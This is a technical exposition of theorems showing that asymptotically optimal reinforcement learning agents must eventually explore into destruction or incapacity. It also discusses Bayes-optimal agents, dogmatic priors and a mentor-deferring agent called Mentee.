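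The proof needs this assumption because an agent that already gets all the reward it can has no reason to explore. If people decided to give an agent near-maximal reward forever, and the agent could recognise this, it could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this basically the same as freezing the agent's policy. They also say that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, the three agents from the previous section, try everything even if there is a heaven.

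Whether the No Heaven assumption holds depends partly on how the designers scale the reward. If the most a vehicle can earn is 0.9 per step, the assumption holds automatically. If the vehicle gets 1 for every uneventful step and loses reward only for mistakes, its value approaches 1 as it stops making mistakes, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### The two theorems

By Theorem 1, if $\mu$ satisfies No Heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event $E$, with probability 1, $E$ happens or becomes inaccessible.

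Theorem 2 gives a slightly weaker result for weak asymptotic optimality. A context occurs *regularly* if the share of steps at which it occurs stays above some positive number in the long run. An event is *regularly accessible* if it meets the condition for access with a context that occurs regularly, not just infinitely often. If $\mu$ satisfies No Heaven and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event $E$ either happens or becomes not regularly accessible.

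The two theorems have different consequences when danger is rare. Suppose a lever that can destroy the agent is within reach only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A strongly optimal agent has to keep pulling the lever because the opportunities never end. But they make up only 20 of the first million steps, and their share goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent with geometric discounting can therefore leave the lever alone forever, because whatever it might be missing at those steps has no effect on the long-run average gap.

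### Why the agent has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues recount that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could not resolve the question and might always be missing out on something huge. An asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have to jump to find out.

Both theorems depend on a "try everything" lemma. The lemma applies to any behaviour $b$ (a computable deterministic policy), any decidable context $C$ that occurs infinitely often, and any number of steps $m$. The agent makes a *try* when it starts in $C$ and does what $b$ prescribes for $m$ consecutive steps. In a No Heaven environment, a strongly optimal agent makes infinitely many tries with probability 1.

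The proof begins with environments in which it would be a mistake to stop trying. For each number $n$, let $\nu_n$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until the agent completes its $n$th try. From that step on, $\nu_n$ gives a reward of 1 forever. A program that can simulate $\mu$, compute $b$ and recognise $C$ can also simulate $\nu_n$. So $\nu_n$ is computable, and the agent has to be asymptotically optimal in it too.

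The agent is *on the $n$th brink* if it has completed exactly $n-1$ tries and one more step of $b$ would complete the next. The optimal value in $\nu_n$ is then 1, because the agent only needs to take that step. If it does, it completes its $n$th try and can never be on the $n$th brink again. An agent that is on the $n$th brink infinitely often therefore never takes that step.

Suppose this happens with positive probability. An agent that always turns back gets the same observations and rewards in $\nu_n$ as in $\mu$, so it cannot tell which of the two it is in. A randomising agent may still have some probability of taking the step next time, but on histories where it never does, the probability that it ever will goes to zero. Its value in $\nu_n$ therefore approaches its value in $\mu$, which No Heaven keeps below 1:

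$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\left[V_{\nu_n}^*(h_{<t}) - V_{\nu_n}^\pi(h_{<t})\right] \;\ge\; 1 - \limsup_{t\to\infty} V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \;>\; 0$$

The gap in $\nu_n$ does not close, so the agent is not strongly optimal, which is a contradiction. Therefore, with probability 1, the agent is on each brink only finitely often.

It remains to show that the agent never stops making tries. The first case is tries that take a single step. If the agent made exactly $n$ of them, every occurrence of $C$ after the last one would put it on the brink of another. Since $C$ keeps occurring, the agent would be on that brink infinitely often, which has probability 0.

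For two-step tries, we already know that the agent takes the first step from $C$ infinitely often. If it completed only $n$ two-step tries, then after the last of them it would still be one step from completing another infinitely often. The same argument extends the result to three steps, and so on to any length. Making only finitely many tries means making exactly 0, or exactly 1, or exactly 2, and so on. Each of these cases has probability 0, so the probability that any of them occurs is also 0.

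The proof only requires the agent to be optimal in every computable environment, including $\nu_n$. The agent doesn't need to believe in $\nu_n$ or calculate anything about it. It can never stop trying, however many tries have been harmless or disappointing, because for every number of tries there is an environment in which the next one would have permanently increased its reward.

### From trying to destruction

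Suppose that destruction is accessible infinitely often. By definition there is a recipe $\pi^E$ that, from a recurring context, destroys the agent within $k$ steps with probability at least $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent carries out this recipe infinitely often. Some of these tries may overlap, so the proof keeps only an infinite set that don't, in order to count each risk once. The probability that the agent survives $n$ of them is then

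$$P(\text{no destruction after } n \text{ tries}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. So either destruction does not stay accessible or it happens with probability 1, as Theorem 1 states.

For example, suppose a lever is always within the agent's reach and each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. The agent has about a 50% chance of surviving 69 pulls, a 37% chance of surviving 100 and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. The lever need not offer any reward for the agent to keep trying it. Even after 499 unrewarded pulls, there is a computable environment in which the 500th brings maximum reward forever.

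The formula is straightforward for a single pull. In a longer, dangerous sequence, an agent's completed tries would mostly be safe if it always stopped when a warning light came on, but the lemma rules this out if a program can recognise the warning. "The agent has started the sequence and the light is on" is then a decidable context. It occurs infinitely often if the agent starts the sequence infinitely often and the light has a fixed chance of coming on, so the agent must also continue past the light infinitely often.

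The proof for weakly optimal agents is incomplete for tries that take more than one step. It follows the same steps as before, with "regularly" in place of "infinitely often". This works for one-step tries such as pulling the lever. After the last pull, the agent is on a brink whenever the lever is within reach, and a gap that recurs regularly keeps the average gap from vanishing. For longer tries, the paper's appendix shows that the agent is not regularly on a brink. Its next step, that the agent is on a brink only finitely often, does not follow, because a weakly optimal agent could start a long try infinitely often without doing so regularly, and always turn back.

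Measuring the gap from the start of the try instead of from the brink can repair the argument, but only if the try is short enough to be worth starting. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and can never earn more than 0.5 per step. At the start of a seven-step try, a reward of 1 forever from the seventh step on is worth at least $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. This exceeds 0.5, so the agent falls short of the optimal value at every occurrence of the context. For an eight-step try the figure is 0.48, which is below 0.5, so the repair fails.

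Neither theorem covers optimality in mean, the one property that Leike and colleagues proved for Thompson sampling. The same proof still works for the lever. If the agent had a positive probability of stopping for good after some number of pulls, its expected gap would not go to zero in the environment where one more pull brings a reward of 1 forever.

### The theorem gives no date

The theorem guarantees infinitely many pulls, but not how soon they come. An agent that pulls the lever with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ will pull it infinitely often. The probability that it survives up to step $T$ is

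$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{0.01}{t}\right) \approx T^{-0.01}$$

which is still about 87% after a million steps. It falls to 50% only at around $7 \times 10^{29}$ steps. At a billion steps per second, this would take more than a thousand times the age of the universe.

The definitions of optimality make this unavoidable. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that they describe *tail events*, so no finite number of steps affects whether an agent meets them. An agent could do nothing for its first billion steps and still be asymptotically optimal.

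The theorem implies that an agent that fully satisfies the guarantee of asymptotic optimality has zero probability of avoiding destruction forever while destruction stays accessible. It doesn't give the probability that a particular system will destroy itself this year, which depends on how often the agent explores, how dangerous its surroundings are and how many steps it takes.

### Every event, good or bad

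The proof holds whether or not $E$ is harmful. $E$ could be the agent finding a hidden supply of reward, winning a game of chess, injuring a person or disabling its own brakes. With probability 1, each of these events either happens or becomes inaccessible.

The definition of an event limits this generality. An event is a set of histories, and a history contains only the agent's actions, observations and rewards. If the agent injures someone and nothing in its history ever reflects the injury, the injury isn't an event in this sense. The agent may well cause such an injury while trying everything, but the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

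The theorem also allows either destruction or incapacity to come first. Suppose the room with the lever also contains a hammer, and each blow has a 1% chance of breaking the lever for good. An agent that repeatedly chooses between the lever and the hammer with equal probability will destroy itself first in half of all cases. In the other half, it breaks the lever first and is safe from then on if the room contains no other danger.

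An agent that finds the hidden supply can still destroy itself later, and as long as No Heaven holds it will keep trying things that might do so. Once it has destroyed itself, it can't find anything. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) describes the same problem in a maze, where an agent that explores every part eventually enters a trapping state and can't continue, so its knowledge of the maze most likely stays incomplete. An agent trapped this way can still count as asymptotically optimal.

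### What "incapacitated" means

The formal condition for incapacity is much milder than the word suggests. It requires only that recognisable opportunities for destruction, with at least some fixed chance of success, stop recurring. If the only dangerous thing in a room is a lever and somebody bolts it down, the agent meets the condition, even though it has lost only the use of the lever.

In a footnote, Cohen and colleagues defend calling an agent "incapacitated" if it can't reach a destroyed state. They concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. But they argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, this inability means a huge loss of capacity compared with normal. Their example is that mental hospitals treat even a pen as giving a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

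The footnote is convincing for agents with broad abilities in an open world. A household robot can ruin itself on the stairs, in the bath, in traffic or with a kitchen knife. To make destruction inaccessible, someone would have to remove all these dangers at once, and it is hard to see how they could do so without also taking away most of what the robot can do. A crash that leaves the robot lying on its back also takes away most of what it can do, and in that case the robot is literally incapacitated.

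The inference from "destruction is inaccessible" to "the agent is incapacitated" is less convincing when other people can remove dangers selectively. Suppose that a robot's designers keep a copy of its software in a vault and rebuild the robot after every crash. If "destroyed" means that no copy is left, destruction may be inaccessible to this robot even though it has lost none of its abilities. But the theorem applies to each event separately. A crash of the current body is still accessible, so with probability 1 the robot will crash. The vault also protects the robot only if the copy is out of its reach, because a robot with any recurring chance of deleting the copy will eventually delete it.

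Summaries of the result tend to drop this distinction. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022), a thesis that restates both theorems, explains "incapacitated" as "essentially it will die", which is stronger than anything the proof establishes. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, calls both destruction and incapacity traps. This is correct in the paper's broad sense of "trap", since an incapacitated agent has no way to reach destruction, but in that sense an agent that is merely well protected from destruction is also in a trap. If a trap has to cut the agent off from something better, incapacity need not be a trap.

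### If the danger shrinks with each try

The condition for access requires a fixed $\varepsilon$, so it excludes dangers that fade. Suppose that the lever becomes safer each time the agent pulls it. The agent still pulls it infinitely often, because the lemma does not depend on the risk. Whether it survives depends on how fast the risk falls:

| Risk of the $n$th pull | Survival after 100 pulls | Survival after 10,000 pulls | Survival forever |
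|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | about $2 \times 10^{-44}$ | 0 |
| 1% divided by $n$ | 95% | 91% | 0 |
| 1% divided by $n^2$ | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

If the risks of the pulls add up to a finite number, as in the last row, the agent has a positive probability of pulling the lever forever without harm. Otherwise, it destroys itself with probability 1, even if the risk per pull goes to zero.

In both of the lower rows, the formal condition classifies destruction as inaccessible because the risk eventually drops below any fixed $\varepsilon$. This makes the word "incapacitated" even less apt, since the agent can pull the lever at any time. In the middle row, the agent will also certainly destroy itself, although the theorem requires only one of the two outcomes and would be satisfied without that. Cohen and colleagues say inaccessibility means "roughly" that no actions can cause the event, but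 that approximation fails in both rows.

Getting better at a task does not make a learning agent safe, because access depends on what the most dangerous available policy would do rather than on what the agent usually does. A vehicle has fewer accidents per kilometre as it learns, and the risk of an ordinary trip may well fall fast enough for the total over all trips to stay finite. But the policy "steer off the bridge" remains about as deadly as before, and the lemma covers that policy too. Only changes in the surroundings, such as a high enough barrier on the bridge, or in what the agent is physically able to do, reduce this risk.

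### Earlier warnings and what the theorem adds

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than low regret, and one might have expected it to allow agents to be cautious.

Four years earlier, Leike's thesis came close to the theorem with an example in which an agent gets a small steady reward but can also walk down an unrewarded path whose length equals its effective horizon. In one environment the path never leads to a reward, and in each of the others it leads to the maximum reward, but only from a certain time step on (1, 2, and so on). The agent can tell these environments apart only by walking the whole path. Since there are infinitely many of them, it has to walk the path infinitely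 often.

The agent loses some reward on the path in this example but isn't in danger. The thesis discusses danger later, repeating the warning about having to explore every trap and summarizing it in a sentence credited to Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." A year later Aslanides, citing Leike, made the same point in *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents. He wrote that an agent in an uncertain environment with traps can't be asymptotically optimal unless it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into them.

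Cohen and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem and corrected it. Ord's sentence is too strong, because an agent that passes a trapdoor once and never comes near it again can be asymptotically optimal without having fallen in. The theorem applies only to dangers that keep coming back. It also allows for a second outcome, in which the danger becomes unreachable, and states the condition on reward under which the result holds.

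The theorem is also broader than the earlier argument. Leike's example concerns one path in a specially constructed class of environments, while the lemma covers every computable behaviour in every recurring context that a program can recognise. There is now a proof that such exploration leads to destruction or incapacity with probability 1, and a version for weakly optimal agents, subject to the gap described above.

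In a forum post also titled *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen calls the result "nothing too surprising" and recommends it mainly to people who want to claim that exploration is dangerous and need something to cite. In the paper, Cohen and colleagues argue that better technology won't remove the difficulty, because the proof applies to any agent, however capable, that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. If the result held only in finite-state models, one could expect the difficulty to disappear in practice as the technology advances, as one might for crashes of self-driving cars. More intelligence would not help, since an agent with perfect beliefs about everything it has seen still can't rule out that the next try would bring maximum reward forever, so it could stop exploring only by giving up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality.

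## The Bayesian answer of exploring only when it seems worth the risk

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when its beliefs make exploring look better than the alternatives, so it may leave some actions untried. Orseau proved that such an agent isn't asymptotically optimal, but this also means it doesn't have to keep pulling a lever until the lever destroys it. Cohen and colleagues remark that, given their theorem, it seems reasonable for an agent to decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

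### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the ideal case of this approach. (Strictly, its class of world-models is slightly larger than the computable environments, because an environment may also stop responding.) Each model $\nu$ starts with the weight

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. A model that takes ten more bits to specify starts with about a thousandth of the weight. After each history, AIXI follows the policy with the highest average value under its updated weights:

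$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

The symbol $\xi$ stands for the *mixture*, the weighted combination of all the models. AIXI is not computable, so it is a theoretical standard rather than a design.

The formula has no separate term for exploration. Some of the policies it compares try something and then react to the result, so those policies' values already include whatever reward the agent expects from knowing more. Likewise, if some models predict that an action leads to disaster, those models lower the average value of every policy that takes the action, in proportion to their weight.

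AIXI's guarantee follows directly from its definition. For any rival policy $\pi$, and with all values measured from the start,

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\left(V_\nu^{\text{AIXI}} - V_\nu^{\pi}\right) \ge 0$$

This guarantee applies to AIXI's average performance across environments, so AIXI may still do worse than a rival in the environment it is actually in. For example, it may lose 0.5 relative to the rival in an environment with a weight of 1%, as long as it gains slightly more than 0.005 on average in the others.

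### One failed try can be enough

Cohen and colleagues show how a Bayesian agent stops exploring in an example with far fewer models than AIXI has. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives nothing before some unknown step $i$ and a reward of 1 from then on, or else it never gives anything. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that action 1 never pays, and a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

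that it starts to pay at step $i$. This is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2 and so on. The discount factor is 0.9, and the steps count from 0.

If the agent always takes action 0, its value is 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries action 1 at step 0, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise takes action 0 forever. With probability 1/4 the agent then gets a reward of 1 at every step. With probability 3/4 it loses one step's reward and gets 1/2 from then on. The value of this policy is

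$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.5 = 0.5875$$

Cohen and colleagues don't work out the full Bayes-optimal policy, but the comparison is enough to show that never exploring isn't optimal.

Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The remaining prior probability is 1/2 for "never" and 1/204 for all later starting steps combined, so by Bayes' rule their probabilities are now 102/103 and 1/103. These probabilities don't change while the agent takes action 0, because action 0 gives the same reward in every model.

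Consider another try at any later step. If action 1 never pays, the try costs one step's reward and the agent's value is at most $0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.45$. In the other models, the value can't be more than 1. The value of trying again is therefore at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\cdot 1 \approx 0.455$$

which is less than the 0.5 the agent gets from action 0. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 starts to pay at step 150, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of its life. It hasn't overlooked this possibility. It gives a late start a probability of about 1% and correctly calculates that, with these beliefs and this discount factor, checking isn't worth the cost.

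How soon the agent gives up depends on how far ahead it looks. The same bound shows that another try can be worthwhile only if the probability that action 1 will ever pay is at least

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}$$

which is 1/11 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 1/1001 for 0.999. After a failed try at step $s$, that probability is $1/(s+3)$. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 therefore stops for good after a failed try at step 9, while one with 0.999 would try again after failing at step 100 but not after failing at step 999.

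The example contains no danger, since a failed try loses the agent only half a unit of reward. Adding some danger shows that a Bayes-optimal agent isn't necessarily cautious. Suppose that the first use of action 1 also has a 10% chance of destroying the agent, which would leave it with a reward of 0 forever. Trying at step 0 is then worth $0.9 \cdot 0.5875 \approx 0.529$, which is still more than the 0.5 that never trying is worth. The risk would have to be about 15% before trying became the worse choice. The agent treats destruction like any other loss of reward, and with a discount factor of 0.9, most of the reward it stands to lose comes from the next few dozen steps.

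### Priors that rule out exploration

The main objection to this approach is that the agent's behavior depends so heavily on the prior. As an extreme case, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy $\pi$ and any threshold $\varepsilon > 0$. This prior gives every computable environment a positive weight, yet it makes following $\pi$ the only optimal choice for AIXI as long as the expected value of $\pi$ stays above $\varepsilon$.

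The construction starts from an ordinary mixture $\xi$, such as AIXI's own. Leike and Hutter add one environment, which we can call $D$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $D$ produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior gives $D$ a weight of 1/2 and $\xi$ a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. (The weights may add up to less than 1, because only their ratio matters.)

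As long as the agent follows $\pi$, its experience is equally likely under $D$ and $\xi$, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio between them unchanged. After any such history, the agent gives $D$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ a probability of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ has the same value under both, while the value of deviating is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 < \varepsilon$$

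With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to permanent zero reward, so it will stick to a policy worth 0.02 even if a different action would bring a reward of 1 at every step. Unlike the agent in the previous example, which tried action 1 before giving up on it, an agent with the dogmatic prior may never explore.

The true environment doesn't have to contain any traps for this to happen. Leike and Hutter point out that a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on any bandit arm with a positive expected reward, or in any loop of a Markov decision process that yields some reward. It can also make the agent predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that looks just one step ahead escapes in the prediction task, because once it has learned that $\pi$ will get the next bit wrong, it has nothing to lose by deviating.

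A second construction works for agents that care only about their first $m$ steps. Leike and Hutter build a prior in which an unknown mask of $m$ bits scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All masks are equally likely, so the agent expects the same rewards whatever it does, and every policy is Bayes-optimal. This prior depends on $m$, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the prior stays fixed.

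These results also affect a proposed definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a prior that favours simple ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. With a dogmatic prior, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible one. There is also a prior for which doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on an arbitrary choice.

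An important exception is that the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if all the agent's world-models are ergodic Markov decision processes and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. In such an environment, the agent can explore everything to a given level of confidence in a fixed number of steps, and as the horizon grows, those steps account for a vanishing share of the reward it cares about. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the agent has to *believe* it is in such an environment, and that it isn't enough for this to be true. The exception therefore depends on building the assumption that mistakes can be undone into the agent's beliefs.

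### The search for a natural prior

A prior's bias can matter even if nobody chose the prior deliberately. A Bayesian can reply that nobody would build an agent with a dogmatic prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that their priors are unnatural. But AIXI's prior depends on a *universal Turing machine*, in effect the programming language that determines how long each program is, and different languages make different environments look simple.

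The choice of universal Turing machine does little harm in pure prediction. When the predictor has to learn a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant, because the next symbol arrives whatever the predictor guessed. An agent's actions, however, determine what data it gets, so a bias against an action can also prevent the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct the bias. Leike and Hutter show that no similar guarantee can exist for AIXI.

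They discuss two ways to single out a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller looked at how likely universal machines are to simulate one another when they run random programs. He hoped to find a stable distribution that could serve as a neutral standard, but found that none exists. The other way is to accept a machine only if it and some reference machine can simulate each other with short programs, so that neither can make a complicated environment look very simple.

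This second test excludes little, as the dogmatic prior shows. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary one. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on the lengths of the programs for the ordinary machine and for the policy $\pi$, and the program for a policy such as "do nothing" is very short. The test would therefore reject an elaborate dogma but not a simple one. Leike and Hutter themselves object that the test only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

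### Learning, safety and the choice between them

A commenter on Cohen's forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* asked why he had called for more theory on the "parenting" of artificial agents instead of recommending Bayes-optimality. Cohen replied that the simplest kind of parenting would involve a Bayes-optimal agent anyway. But one can't say much about how far such an agent will explore or how much it will learn, because almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

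He accepted that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one. However, nothing shows that its balance is the right one. If people are available to guide the agent to situations where learning and safety conflict less, he saw no reason not to use them.

The best reply on the Bayesian side came from a commenter who had looked for a weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality and kept coming back to maximizing expected reward. The commenter observed that this happens as soon as we want a strategy to do well across the environments we think we are designing it for. Some environments then have to count for more than others, and a prior states how much more. Asymptotic optimality avoids this weighting by requiring success in every computable environment, but the "try everything" lemma shows the downside of that requirement. Even Thompson sampling,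 BayesExp and Inq depend on their priors except in the limit.

Another commenter argued that people already know enough to skip most exploration, since nobody has to check every day whether the laws of physics have changed. Cohen answered that we are only "pretty sure" they won't change tomorrow, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty we must still either give up knowledge, and perhaps good policies with it, or destroy ourselves. He compared the safe option to slowing down science in certain areas out of fear of what researchers might discover.

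The Bayesian reply is convincing where the designers know what is dangerous. If they know that steering off a bridge destroys the vehicle, they can put this into the vehicle's prior, so it never has to test it. The reply is much less convincing for dangers nobody has thought of. In the heaven-or-hell environment, an agent that gives action $\alpha$ a 60% chance of leading to heaven will take it, and one that gives it a 40% chance will take $\beta$. Both agents are Bayes-optimal, but one of them ends up in hell. Pessimism, which judges each policy by its worst credible world-model, changes the decision rule but still needs a prior to determine which models are credible.

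Cohen suggests keeping the Bayesian agent but changing the experience it learns from. A theorem by Hutter, which the thesis restates, gives this some support. A Bayes-optimal agent may not explore enough on its own to become asymptotically optimal, but if it learns from the history of another policy that explores thoroughly enough, it learns all it needs to act optimally from then on.

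## Letting a mentor do the exploring

In his forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen says that exploration isn't safe, so "a person or some trusted entity" should do it instead of the agent. In his paper with Catt and Hutter, he applies this advice to a Bayesian agent called Mentee. On most steps, Mentee maximizes expected reward under its beliefs, as AIXI does. On the others, it *defers*, letting a mentor pick the action.

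Cohen and colleagues avoid calling the mentor an expert, because their results hold even if the mentor is far from optimal. The mentor only has to avoid causing the harms that the designers fear from reckless exploration. That probably means a pilot for a flying task and a surgeon for surgery. The mentor could also be an older program that the designers trust to be safe, which Mentee might then learn to outperform.

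The mentor has to avoid danger but doesn't have to recognise it. If a mentor could recognise every risky action in time, a simpler arrangement would be to let the agent act and have the mentor block its mistakes. Saunders and colleagues proposed this in 2018, with a person blocking catastrophic actions until a program trained on those interventions could take over. Cohen and colleagues agree that this is better where it works, and compare it to keyhole surgery because it disturbs a successful agent so little. But people avoid many disasters only because the steps leading to them are long and strange. A technician who would never think of typing a certain sequence of forty commands may watch an agent type the first thirty without realising where they lead. Cohen and Hutter raise the same objection to relying on a mentor who intervenes in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*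 (2020).

### When Mentee defers

Some earlier "ask for help" agents asked when their best and worst actions looked about equally good. Others asked when a very low reward seemed likely or when the current state didn't resemble any known one. In an environment with finitely many states, an agent can also take only actions it has seen the mentor take from the same state, as Kosoy's 2019 agent does. This doesn't work in general environments, where no situation exactly repeats.

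Mentee instead defers to the mentor more often the more it expects to learn by watching. Its beliefs consist of the usual weights $w(\nu)$ over world-models, which it updates at every step, and weights $w(\pi)$ over policies the mentor might be following, which it updates only after the mentor acts. Realizability has to hold for both, so the true environment $\mu$ and the mentor's true policy $\pi^h$ must each start with a positive weight.

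Let $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_m(h_{<t})$ be the information Mentee expects to gain, about the environment and the mentor together, if the mentor takes the next $m$ steps. Mentee calculates it from its current beliefs about what the mentor would do and how the environment would respond. It converts this gain into a number between 0 and 1,

$$g_m(h_{<t}) = \min\{1,\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}_m(h_{<t})/m\}$$

and defers with probability

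$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m \ge 1}\;\sum_{k<m} \frac{g_m(h_{<t-k})}{m^2(m+1)}$$

(In the first few steps, $k$ can't reach back past the start of the history.)

The outer sum covers stretches of every length $m$ because Mentee can learn some facts only after the mentor has been in control for a while. Dividing by $m$ gives the expected gain per step, and the constant $\eta$ sets how strongly Mentee responds to it. Because of the denominator $m^2(m+1)$, the $m$ terms for each length add up to at most $1/(m(m+1))$, which is 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 for the first three lengths. These limits add up to 1 over all lengths, so $\beta$ is always a valid probability. For example, if the expected gain has lately been half a bit per step for stretches of every length, and $\eta$ is 0.1, Mentee defers with a probability of 5%.

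The index $k$ counts how many steps ago a stretch would have begun. Like Inq, Mentee decides again at every step, so the gain it expected at the start of a stretch must be counted at each of the $m$ steps. A term of size $\rho$ then gives the mentor at least a $\rho^m$ chance of staying in control for the whole stretch. Unlike Mentee, Inq carries out the most informative plan itself, however dangerous it is.

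In a two-armed bandit with unknown odds, the expected information gain shrinks as the agent pulls an arm. If the agent starts out considering every payout probability for an arm equally likely, it expects to gain 0.28 bits of information about that arm from the first pull. After ten pulls, half of them successful, it expects about 0.06 bits from the next one, and after a hundred, again half successful, about 0.007 bits. Since $\beta$ depends on what is left to learn and not on how much time has passed, it can rise again, for example when a vehicle that has only driven in the city reaches its first mountain road.

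### What the theorems promise

Cohen and colleagues prove two results, both of which hold with probability 1. The probability of deferring goes to zero:

$$\beta(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

and the value of Mentee's policy $\pi^M$ is in the limit at least that of the mentor's:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V_\mu^{\pi^M}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi^h}(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0$$

The second statement means that for any margin, such as 0.01, there is a time after which Mentee's value never falls more than that margin below the mentor's.

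The two results matter because one agent achieves both in general environments, while either is easy to achieve alone. An agent could satisfy the first by never deferring and the second by always deferring, but always deferring would use up the mentor's time and make it impossible to outperform the mentor.

The "try everything" lemma doesn't apply to Mentee because Mentee only has to do as well as the mentor, not find every reward that one more pull of the lever might bring. If the mentor never pulls the lever, the mentor never gets those rewards, so Mentee can do as well without pulling it.

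A commenter on the forum post asked for a guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality that would still be useful. Cohen answered that there wasn't really a good one and offered only the second theorem. The paper leaves open whether there is a guarantee stronger than matching a benchmark but weaker than the kind of optimality that leads to destruction or incapacity.

### How finite information leads to both results

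The proof is largely the one for Inq, except that the agent also has to learn the mentor's policy. Mentee's prior has finite entropy, which limits how much information it can expect to gain in its lifetime. Its initial beliefs about the environment and the mentor are independent, so the total entropy $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the sum of their entropies.

Let $\rho_t$ be the term in $\beta$ for an $m$-step stretch that begins at step $t$. By the formula, the information Mentee expects from this stretch is at least $m^3(m+1)\rho_t/\eta$, and the mentor completes the stretch with probability at least $\rho_t^m$. If $\rho_t$ stayed above some positive number infinitely often, Mentee would expect to gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible. Carrying the calculation through gives

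$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \rho_t^{\,m+1}\right] \le \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{m^2(m+1)\,w(\mu)\,w(\pi^h)}$$

Each term therefore goes to zero with probability 1, and so does $\beta$. The denominator contains the prior weights because the bound on information holds on average over everything Mentee considers possible, and the truth is only one of those possibilities.

The bound is finite but can be very large. With 1,024 equally likely environments, 1,024 equally likely mentor policies and $\eta = 0.1$, the right-hand side for one-step stretches is about a million. That would allow the one-step term to exceed 0.1 on as many as 100 million steps. The bound also doesn't limit the total number of deferrals, so as far as this proof shows, the mentor may always need to be available. A term that shrinks like $1/t$, for example, has a finite sum of squares but an infinite sum.

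Once the expected information gain from the mentor controlling the next $m$ steps is close to zero, Mentee's predictions of what would happen under the mentor's control must be nearly right. The proof bounds the squared prediction error by the expected information gain divided by the lowest weight Mentee ever gives the true pair of environment and mentor, and that lowest weight is above zero with probability 1. Mentee's predictions about its own policy also converge to the truth, as a Bayesian agent's always do under realizability.

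The proof requires a bounded horizon, as Inq's proof does, to get from predictions to values. Accurate predictions over some fixed number of steps are then enough for an accurate value.

Suppose the mentor's policy is repeatedly worth 0.7 while Mentee's own is worth only 0.6. Whenever Mentee doesn't defer, it follows the policy with the highest estimated value, so it must estimate its own policy's value to be at least as high as the mentor's. At least one of the two estimates is then wrong by 0.05 or more. Both estimates converge to the true values, so a gap this large can occur only finitely many times. A plain Bayesian agent is guaranteed to learn the value of its own policy, but not of any other. Deferring also gives Mentee accurate beliefs about the mentor's policy, though not about any better policy that neither of them follows.

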